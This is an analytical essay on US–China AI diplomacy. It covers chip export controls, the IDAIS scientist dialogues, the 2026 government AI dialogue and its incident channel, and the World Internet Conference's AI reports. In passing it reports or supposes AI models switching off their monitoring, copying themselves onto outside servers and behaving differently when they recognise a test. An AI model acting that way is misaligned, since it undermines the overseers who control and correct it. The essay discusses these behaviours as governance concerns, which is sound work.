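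The controls' effect on the likelihood of agreements is the hardest to judge. They don't prevent modest cooperation, since the two governments agreed on an AI alert system in September 2026 with the controls still in force, though their official talks left chips out. An agreement to limit AI training would be a much harder test, because China would presumably ask for chips in return. The most useful evidence would be how Chinese officials discuss the controls among themselves, which a China specialist has a better chance than most people of finding out.

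### One finding with two uses

Suppose a client in early 2025 asks an analyst how much computing power DeepSeek has. The analyst starts with the reported 50,000 chips, which Amodei describes as a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The split below is assumed for illustration, and the last column converts each type by its rated speed.

| Chip | Number | Status in January 2025 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
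| H100 | 10,000 | Banned since its release | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Legal | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | | 24,500 |

The H100s provide about 41% of DeepSeek's computing power. DeepSeek could have obtained them only through smuggling, although Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls. The H20s make up 60% of the chips but only 18% of the computing power, so banning them would have less effect than their number suggests. A ban would still have some effect, because H20s are good at running models, which developers do a lot when they train models to reason. An official who wants to tighten the controls would also want to know who sold the H100s, through which country, and whether the sellers have more.

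Now suppose that the United States and China have agreed to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and that inspectors visit large data centres every three months. At V3's efficiency, each H100 equivalent performs about 330 trillion useful operations per second. DeepSeek's chips would need

10²⁶ ÷ (24,500 × 3.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 12.4 million seconds, or 143 days.

Inspectors would visit at least once during a secret run. But if the analyst had missed another 20,000 H100s, the run would take only 79 days and could fit between two visits. Negotiators could therefore use the same report to work out how often to inspect, and how accurate the count must be before they can rely on that schedule.

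The two clients would want different details, though. The official needs the names of sellers and shipping companies, while the negotiators need the margin of error, the locations of the data centres and some idea of what DeepSeek would agree to show an inspector. An analyst with three months and one client will probably research only that client's questions.

Publishing the report could also help one use and harm the other. If it leads to sanctions on a supplier, Chinese companies will try harder to hide their chips, and the next count will be less accurate. Export controls push some chips into the black market, where inspectors can't easily find them, but the licences also create records of legal sales that would help inspectors.

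### Who pays for the analysis

Governments pay analysts, directly or through contracts, mostly to find out how far behind China is, what it can't make for itself and who is breaking the rules. Companies also pay for analysis, and the November rule has given them more reason to. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators, cloud companies and chip designers to recheck their customers, which is work for people who can trace Chinese ownership. Investors want to know how the rules will affect sales. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis is tracking $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

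The lack of a way to verify an AI agreement isn't costing any company billions, so work on verification probably has to rely on philanthropists and a few governments, whose priorities can change. AI developers also employ analysts, but a developer competing with Chinese companies has a commercial interest in some of their conclusions. Anthropic, for example, may be right about chip export controls, but the controls also limit its rivals.

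80,000 Hours warns that national-security think tanks may face more pressure than research groups with a longer-term focus to respond to policymakers' desire for strategic advantage. The longer-term groups probably leave more room to look for coordination that favours neither side, though their work may be less immediately relevant to policy. Its examples of these groups include the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Center on Long-Term Risk, while its list of think tanks for China analysts includes CSET, CNAS, Carnegie and Brookings. The Centre for the Governance of AI appears on both lists, so an applicant needs to look at the particular team and its funders.

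Colleagues can change an analyst's views without anyone giving an order. 80,000 Hours warns about "influence by osmosis", particularly among people who have little empathy for the other country, and advises analysts to keep trying to understand that country's perspective. An analyst who looks for smugglers every day will see many examples of Chinese deception and few of Chinese restraint, while one who attends friendly dialogues every day will have the opposite problem. This may partly explain the shift that the Cairo Review describes, from misuse in general to China in particular, although some of the people involved may simply have found the evidence about China persuasive.

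An analyst can serve both aims when establishing facts, since an accurate count of chips is useful for either. Serving both is harder when deciding what to study and what to recommend. Analysts at think tanks close to government have a better chance of being heard. Experts from CSET, CNAS and the Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, have all testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. But being heard is much less useful if analysts can't report unwelcome findings.

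Before taking a job, a candidate could ask for an example of a report that disappointed its funder, perhaps by finding that a control had failed or that a Chinese developer was weaker than feared. They could also ask whether staff may publish work on verification and discuss it with Chinese researchers. If staff may do neither, the candidate would have to work on agreements somewhere else, or later in their career, after some years of thinking mainly about how to win.

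## The International Dialogues on AI Safety as a test of unofficial diplomacy

Unlike think-tank analysts, who usually write for one side, people who convene expert talks need both sides to attend. The best-known example of such talks in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial, or Track II, meetings between senior scientists, mainly from China and the West. Its founders are Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University.

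FAR.AI, an American safety nonprofit, ran the first meeting, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The organizing team became the Safe AI Forum, which has been independent of FAR.AI since 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

### Five meetings and five statements

| Meeting | Organisers' partners | What the statement asked for |
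|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Lab | Required safety testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, research on safer designs |
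| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The Beijing statement was much more specific than the Oxford one. According to the summary in FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the scientists wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice they added that developers must show their own governments that their systems won't cross such lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

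The scientists declared in Shanghai that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A model that switches off its monitoring when a tester tells it to has the capability, and one that does so unprompted, because the monitoring is in its way, also has the propensity. This was a stronger claim than those in earlier statements, which had mostly warned about future systems. Nearly half the signatories were at Chinese institutions.

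The London statement turned to misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carries the full text in both languages. The scientists predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would have some of the hacking abilities of states. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and to fix them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The hacking prediction looks right so far, since anyone could download GLM-5.3 about five months later.

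People at Chinese institutions made up 4 of the 19 signatories at Oxford, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 12 of 32 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai, according to a count of the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The head of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. None of the four lists identifies anyone as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

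FAR.AI says the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 (Packard Foundation, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*). The forum had nine staff in December 2025, when it advertised a junior operations job paying at least $68,750 in the United States (Harsimran, *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate/Specialist*). Nine people on that salary would cost about $620,000 a year, so most of the forum's money must come from other sources.

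### How Track II could lead to policy

Private experts can discuss options that an official can't raise without seeming to make an offer. If they meet often enough, they may also start to trust each other. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* treats these as two theories, one about new ideas and one about trust. Under both theories, the experts still have to understand one another's terms, brief officials at home and persuade them to act. The evidence that IDAIS has done these things gets weaker at each step.

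The main sign of trust is that people come back. Seven people, including the four founders, signed all of the first four statements. Contact also continues between the main meetings, as when the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Tsinghua in March 2026 for a seminar on AI safety, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Someone who felt misled would probably have stopped coming, but returning doesn't show that a participant would believe a surprising claim from the other side.

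Shared vocabulary is easier to trace. The phrase "red lines" appears in the Beijing statement, then in the Venice and Shanghai statements, and also in the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). However, 8 of the 14 members of the Singapore steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, so this is largely one group reusing its own term. It would mean more if a developer or ministry with no link to the group started using the phrase in the same sense.

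FAR.AI reports that the scientists met senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". It doesn't name the officials and, as an organiser, has an incentive to describe the meeting favourably. Still, some Chinese participants clearly have access to the government. According to 80,000 Hours, Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua's AI governance institute, chairs an expert committee that the science ministry set up.

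Access to Washington seems weaker. FAR.AI's accounts mention policymakers in Venice but no serving American officials. Less than two weeks after the London meeting, Xue and Max Tegmark, who had both signed earlier statements, spoke at a public Capitol Hill event that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired (Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026)). The event put them in contact with an American politician, but not with anyone who runs American AI policy.

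Several Chinese policies resemble what the scientists asked for. China's emergency plan listed AI security incidents five months after the Venice statement called for emergency preparedness. Two months after the Shanghai meeting, China released the governance framework that made "prevent loss of control" a principle. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

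But none of this shows that IDAIS caused the policies. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, signed none of the first four statements. According to the newsletter *Special Edition*, he warned at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control, so China's leaders had at least one other source for the idea. Better evidence would be an official's account of where a policy came from, or an unusual proposal that appeared in an IDAIS statement first and in a government document later.

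### What historians credit to Pugwash

Supporters of Track II diplomacy usually cite the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Canada to discuss nuclear weapons. American and Soviet scientists had almost nowhere else to talk about security. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

Its best-known success concerns missile defence. American scientists argued that, contrary to what many people thought, defences against incoming missiles could make a country less safe. If one side builds defences, the other can build more missiles to overwhelm them, which speeds up the arms race. Defences also reward whoever attacks first in a crisis, because the attacker's defences then have to stop only the few missiles the enemy has left. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of two defensive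 sites in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and later cut the limit to one.

Rani, drawing mainly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, finds strong evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the Americans' argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. The small gatherings around the conferences seem to have been crucial. Rani finds no evidence that the two sides invented a new policy together, since the Americans had worked out the argument before they arrived.

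The evidence is much less clear about what happened after the Soviet scientists went home. The scientists had access to Soviet leaders, but there is very little record of what they said to them. Soviet leaders also wanted an arms agreement for its own sake and may already have decided that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they would have signed anyway. Rani thinks this is about as likely as the scientists' advice having been crucial. She still calls the treaty a big win for Track II. A commenter on her post objected that this didn't fit with even odds, which seems right. Pugwash may well have had a large effect, but even in its best case, the odds that its advice was crucial are roughly even.

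Other assessments are more favourable. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an online encyclopedia entry, cites a literature review commissioned by Open Philanthropy that found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both the 1963 test ban and the 1972 treaty. In 1972 the head of the Soviet group credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. But he was trying to justify continued government support, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. Clavarino, one of the historians in that forum, calls Pugwash's impact on governments probably the hardest question to assess. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, attributes part of the difficulty to the privacy of the meetings, which also helps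 participants talk.

Scientists had less direct influence in Washington. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel's 2025 slides for Pugwash, Congress began to listen to scientific critics of missile defence only after the Army tried to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs and residents protested. By 1972, he writes, Nixon had to trade away the American system for limits on the Soviet one. This suggests that expert dialogue works best where domestic politics already favours its conclusion. Rani similarly stresses windows of opportunity.

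Email and academic conferences make it much easier for IDAIS participants to stay in touch than it was for Pugwash scientists. But American and Chinese AI researchers already work together a great deal, so the dialogues add less than Pugwash did in 1957. Pugwash also had more time. The missile treaty came 15 years after the first conference and eight years after the Soviet delegation's head began to change his mind. Fifteen years after the Oxford meeting would be 2038, which may be too late for the systems that worry the signatories. The five IDAIS meetings have lasted only about two weeks in total, so workshops and private visits may matter more than the statements.

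### Other unofficial channels

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It is closer to traditional arms control than IDAIS is, because it includes military uses of AI and draws more on foreign-policy experts. The two dialogues overlap through Fu Ying, who heads the Tsinghua centre and signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. A small group can easily carry ideas between the two, but losing one or two people could damage both.

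The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, so it reached several developers missing from the first four IDAIS lists. It describes itself as an agreement on technical research priorities, not a policy document, which probably made it easier to sign. One part compares ten principles that engineers could apply to AI agents without waiting for a treaty, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

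There are also smaller channels. Scott Singer of Carnegie's China AI Initiative convenes Track II dialogues alongside his research, according to his biography in Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The two governments now have their own AI talks, which gives unofficial groups somewhere to send proposals. But if officials can raise technical questions with each other directly, they may need the unofficial groups less.

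### Objections to unofficial talks

Critics say, largely correctly, that the participants have no power, but this is also why they can speak freely. The main difficulty is finding people who are free to explore an idea and can still get a minister or chief executive to listen. IDAIS seems better at finding them on the Chinese side, but good access to Beijing won't be enough if the American government is the one that needs persuading.

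A related worry, which the history of Pugwash supports, is that Chinese participants can't go beyond what the Party allows. In a study discussed in the forum by Evangelista and colleagues, the historian Gordon Barrett found that the Party briefed Chinese delegates before meetings, questioned them afterwards and cared more about their politics than their scientific knowledge. He thinks China used the meetings partly to hide its nuclear ambitions. China withdrew around the time of its first nuclear test in 1964. John Krige, another historian in the forum, replies that Western delegates weren't independent either. Jerome Wiesner, the American president's science adviser, needed no briefing because he already shared official views.

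Krige is right that neither side was free of its government, but a scientist who can criticise official policy without punishment is still freer than one who can't. Official control has one useful side effect. The Soviet government monitored its delegation closely, so it heard the American arguments whether or not the delegates wanted to repeat them. Chinese officials may hear the arguments made at IDAIS in the same way.

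These limits probably affect what the statements leave out. The London text is about non-state attackers and doesn't mention hacking by the Chinese or American governments, or chip export controls. The participants may have left out such subjects because they couldn't agree on joint wording, so the omissions aren't evidence of agreement.

The same people do meet repeatedly. Of the 32 signatories in Shanghai, 21 had signed an earlier statement. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues on the governments' AI summits, has 30 authors, six of whom had signed or would later sign an IDAIS statement. Some repetition is necessary, since the Soviet delegation's head needed several conversations before he changed his mind. But people who already agree can meet for years without persuading anyone new. The Chinese side brought more newcomers to Shanghai,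 where 8 of its 15 signatories were new, compared with 3 of the 17 others. Two of those eight came from a research institute under the industry ministry, and newcomers like them are the most likely to carry an argument into government.

The most damaging objection is that signing a statement requires no sacrifice. Zhipu is a useful test because its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in 2024 and its chief scientist signed the Venice statement. The company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, the kind of step that the London statement had recommended four months earlier. But FAR.AI's summary of the red lines included systems that enable cyberattacks, and by that summary both GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview arguably crossed one. The signatures didn't stop either company from developing such a model.

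A statement can still be useful if each side learns from it what the other's experts believe, or if officials can cite it as a respectable source. It would be more useful if the signatories promised something that others could check. For instance, companies could commit to a minimum testing period before they release model weights, and report at the next meeting whether they had kept to it.

### Which jobs need a China specialist

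Much of the work of running a dialogue doesn't require knowledge of China. The Safe AI Forum's events associate books venues, arranges transport and hires translators, and the job advertisement doesn't list Chinese as a requirement. The operations job that Harsimran advertised is mostly recruitment, internal systems and administration.

A specialist is most useful for choosing whom to invite. Two professors at Tsinghua may look equally eminent, but one might advise a ministry while the other has no contact with officials. The specialist also has to judge whether a participant who avoids a question disagrees, doesn't know or can't say. After the meeting, someone must work out which officials to approach and how to present the statement to them. The forum's director, Fynn Heide, had this kind of background. He researched Chinese technology policy at three organisations and then at the Centre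 for the Governance of AI, according to FAR.AI's *Fynn Heide*.

The statements also need someone who can closely compare the English and Chinese texts. The London statement's English text ends with a reference to "trillions of dollars and millions of lives". The official Chinese translation that Tsinghua published has 数千亿美元 and 数千万条生命, which mean hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese text also describes some damage from cyberattacks as hard to avoid, where the English has "likely". A current AI model would probably catch the mismatched numbers, but a person still has to decide which differences matter.

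There are very few full-time jobs of this kind. Judging by the Safe AI Forum's research posts and advertisements, perhaps half of its nine staff needed to know China well, and in June 2026 80,000 Hours' job board listed no openings there. Four people from Concordia AI helped lead, write or administer the Singapore Consensus. At a rough guess, 15 to 40 people worldwide, including those at Carnegie, Brookings and a few similar groups, spend most of their time on unofficial AI talks and need to know China well.

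Many more people take part while holding another job. The signatories are mostly professors, executives and heads of institutes, and 80,000 Hours notes that think-tank researchers may lead or join such dialogues as part of their work. Becoming good at verification, model testing or Chinese AI policy is therefore a more reliable plan for a newcomer than waiting for a job organizing dialogues, and that expertise also gives both sides a reason to invite them.

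## The official US–China AI dialogue of 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after the IDAIS scientists had already met twice. Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no second round followed.

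That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to understand because it covered a single decision. It also required little of either leader, since neither had proposed giving that decision to a machine. A year later, Helen Toner of CSET said the two governments were "barely talking at all".

### From New York to Shenzhen

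Talks resumed through trade officials. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent presented this as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, and Greer said chip export controls were not up for discussion. Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

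China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Two days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

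The two governments described the outcome a little differently. The American wording on the dialogue comes from a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The last row compares what each side reported after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

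| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Human control | Humans take part in military decisions | AI "always remains under human control" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", but Xinhua kept writing "AI". Donald Trump's administration uses the new term for AI in general. Its literal Chinese translation, 超级智能, usually means AI far beyond human ability, so a Chinese official who read it that way might not count an attack using today's models as an incident. A specialist who noticed this could get both sides to define the term before anyone relies on it.

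Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the promised November round took place as a separate meeting. Published accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the two presidents, with no AI delegations. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the leaders' meeting might itself be the next exchange, in which case the round did take place. If officials also met separately, neither government seems to have publicised it. On 23 November the Brookings Institution held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*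 (2026), which it advertised as covering how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel.

The leaders agreed on few details. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and wouldn't allow it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety risks, but doesn't mention the incident channel.

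AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the most specific result in an interview the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but then spoke of "major military actions" and a "major military operation". The first version would cover a ship's defences that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, while the later ones probably would not. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, since someone who approves a thousand targets in ten minutes is involved in a sense. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. The pledge covers far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone has broken it.

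Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A date for talks between AI officials would be better evidence of a working dialogue than another general statement about human control.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose a Chinese developer finds that a model it is testing has copied itself onto outside servers, some of them in the United States. The developer would have to tell a Chinese ministry. If the ministry decided the incident was serious enough to report, it would send a warning to a particular office in Washington. Someone on duty there would have to understand the message and know which American companies to call. Those companies would look for the copies, and Washington would tell Beijing what they had found.

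The governments haven't said how most of this would happen. Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

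The hardest part to settle is probably how serious an AI incident must be to require an alert. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Officials can usually recognise that kind of accident, but AI incidents range from a model ignoring an instruction to one attacking a power grid.

Suppose developers in one country have 200 incidents a year, and the other government could usefully help with four. If officials report all 200, only 2% of the alerts matter, and the people receiving them will soon stop reading carefully. If officials report only the five that look worst, they might miss two of the four. A sensible reporting threshold depends on how often serious incidents look minor at first, and nobody has good data on that.

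Governments also have reasons to report too little. An alert could reveal what a secret model can do and how badly its developer secured it. The government that sends the alert takes that risk, while much of the benefit may go to the other country, another case of the free-rider problem. The threshold therefore probably has to be specific enough that officials can't easily justify not sending a warning.

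Open-weight models cause a different problem, because DeepSeek can't see what people do with copies of its models on their own computers. When someone broke into South Korean banks using a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, the banks and the South Korean government were better placed than Beijing to notice. A channel only for warnings about a government's own models would miss attacks like this. It would be more useful if either government could also ask the other for help, for example in finding out who made a tool. Washington and Beijing would also have to decide whether to tell each other about attacks on other countries.

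A warning is useless if nobody answers or believes it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government warned about a runaway AI model might suspect that the warning was a cover story for a deliberate attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis. Regular test messages would be an easy way to start. The governments also need to decide whether to use this channel or the one between their armed forces for a military accident involving AI.

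### What three specialists wanted from the talks

The discussion at Brookings on 6 October, reported by China Daily, focused on workable first steps rather than a grand agreement. Matt Sheehan wanted technical exchanges as something "short of cooperation". These could cover the tendency of some models to behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes (closed computer environments for testing) that can contain such models. Each country could use what it learned without any promise from the other, so the exchanges could help even if the two sides trust each other very little.

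Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would discuss a few worrying incidents, including some already public, without first negotiating what each government must disclose. Officials would get little new information at first, but the discussions could help them find out whether they mean the same thing by "a serious incident", and they would risk very little by trying.

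Chan also thought the talks' official status mattered. Other Chinese institutions can take approval from China's leaders as a sign that they may discuss the subject too. That could help unofficial dialogues, because a Chinese laboratory that was nervous about meeting foreigners may be more willing once Xi has endorsed the topic. Nobody has yet shown that Chinese participation has increased since September.

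James Andrew Lewis thought it was too early for arms control and preferred to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. If he is right, people who can compare Chinese and American testing standards will be more useful over the next few years than people who design inspections. In that case, governments may not use work on verification for some time, but someone still has to do it before an arms-control agreement becomes possible.

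Sheehan suggested two realistic results for November: turning the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue, and setting up a channel to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan hoped for both and thought them feasible. By early December, the governments had agreed to both in principle but had published neither a schedule nor any procedure for the channel.

### Who does the work

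Since Geneva, responsibility for the dialogue has shifted from technology and foreign policy officials to trade and finance officials. China's Commerce Ministry says it will continue follow-up work with the United States through the trade consultations.

This arrangement has some advantages. He Lifeng is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, far senior to the Foreign Ministry official who went to Geneva, so he can get decisions from the top more easily. The September trade consultations were the eighth round, so the officials already know one another and have reasons to keep meeting. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stable relations less dependent on the two leaders.

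But these officials also have to negotiate over tariffs, rare earths and farm exports, which leaves them less time for AI. If the trade talks break down, the AI talks may stop as well. Either government could also offer cooperation on safety in return for a trade concession, which would be a poor way to treat something both countries need. Trade negotiators also don't usually deal with questions like Sheehan's about sandboxes.

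Neither government appears to have named the working-level staff or outside advisers for the AI talks, so it is hard to tell whether China specialists have much influence on them. The White House cut its National Security Council staff in May 2025, and the State Department dismissed more than 1,300 employees that July. There is no good public count of how many of them worked on China or how many the government has since replaced. The clearest growth is in CAISI's testing of Chinese models, which is mainly technical work.

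The incident channel would create few jobs. After holidays and sick leave, one employee covers about 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees. Keeping both a Mandarin speaker and a technical expert on duty takes about ten. Washington could reduce that number by giving the work to an existing operations centre. Preparing the regular dialogue would take more people, but most of them would probably be existing government officials.

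The official talks have so far left plenty for outsiders to do. The two presidents didn't define "minimum guardrails", so they are unlikely to draft a list of reportable incidents, and trade officials may not have time to. Specialists outside government could propose a list in English and Chinese, test it on past incidents, and invite Chinese and American experts to practise sending and answering alerts. They could begin with public incidents, as Chan suggests, which wouldn't require secret information. Some outside groups already have relevant experience. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly, Mishra and Murphy work, has a project on communications systems for preventing conflict. Officials may never read what these groups produce, so each team needs someone who knows the people preparing the talks.

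The official dialogue probably slightly increases demand for people who already know China and AI well, and it changes where they can be most useful. An American who speaks Mandarin and wants to work on the talks should consider the Treasury and the trade representative's office as well as the State Department. A background in economics may help them get hired, and they could then learn enough about AI testing to explain it to colleagues.

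The dialogue is a weaker reason to begin training now. Someone who starts 18 months of full-time Mandarin study today will finish in mid-2028, about half a year before Trump's term ends. The talks that began in Geneva did not continue after the last change of president, and the present ones also depend heavily on what the two leaders want. A newcomer would be safer learning something that another government, a think tank or a developer would still need if the talks ended, such as how Chinese companies test their models and report failures.

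## The World Internet Conference and the risk of lending legitimacy

Unlike IDAIS, which is run by scientists, the World Internet Conference is chaired by the head of China's internet regulator. The conference promotes state control of the internet, and respected foreign experts may lend it legitimacy by joining its work on AI safety.

The conference's AI Safety and Governance Program published its first report in November 2025 and its second a year later. Zeng Yi and Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led both. Both reports list Zeng at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The first also lists him at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the second at Renmin University.

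### Who runs the conference

The conference began in 2014 as an annual meeting in the town of Wuzhen. In July 2022 it became what it calls an international organisation, with headquarters in Beijing. The World Internet Conference (2024) names six founders. Two are Chinese state bodies that manage domain names and respond to cyberattacks. The others are Alibaba, Tencent, a research laboratory in Zhejiang province, and the GSMA, a trade association for mobile operators and the only founder from outside China.

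The members' general assembly meets once every five years, so a council runs the organisation in between. Zhuang Rongwen, director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, chaired the council meeting in November 2025 that confirmed new leaders for the AI committee, according to China Daily (2025). His agency censors the Chinese internet and writes many of the country's AI rules. He still held both posts that December, when four of his deputies attended the conference's new year reception (China Daily, *WIC holds 2026 New Year reception in Beijing*, 2025).

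The Communist Party's publicity chiefs also take part. One spoke at the founding ceremony, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022), and his successor gave a keynote at the 2025 summit, according to WIPO's *Director General Daren Tang Extended Congratulations via Video*.

It is less clear who pays for all this. The conference's description of itself doesn't name its funders, and neither do the credits of the two AI reports.

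### What the two reports say

The table compares two World Internet Conference reports, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using a count of the names in each report's recommended citation.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| People named | 76 | 110 |
| Based outside China | About 12 | About 22 |
| Writing group | Chinese institutions and conference staff | Chinese institutions and conference staff |
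| US-style export controls | Criticised | Not discussed |
| Military AI | Discussed briefly | Excluded |
| State surveillance and censorship | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Both reports take loss of control seriously. The first proposes an international emergency system that could suspend dangerous research or halt a deployment. The second warns that "Humanity currently lacks rigorous scientific guarantees" that superintelligence will remain controllable, and urges caution in research towards it until such guarantees exist. As evidence, it cites IDAIS statements and incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models affected real systems during tests.

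Both reports concentrate on fraud, fake videos and cyberattacks when they discuss misuse. The second also recommends that developers release open models in phases, according to what the models can do and how people could misuse them. Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which have both published open-weight models, contributed to the second report.

The first report contains much more of China's diplomatic language. Its last chapter takes part of its title from Xi Jinping's slogan about a "community with a shared future for humankind". It calls for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance, defends each country's "AI governance rights", and criticises export controls and rules that "small cliques" of countries write for themselves. People who don't work for the Chinese government could agree with some of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself had criticised American talk of a race, though that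 doesn't show that he wrote or endorsed these passages.

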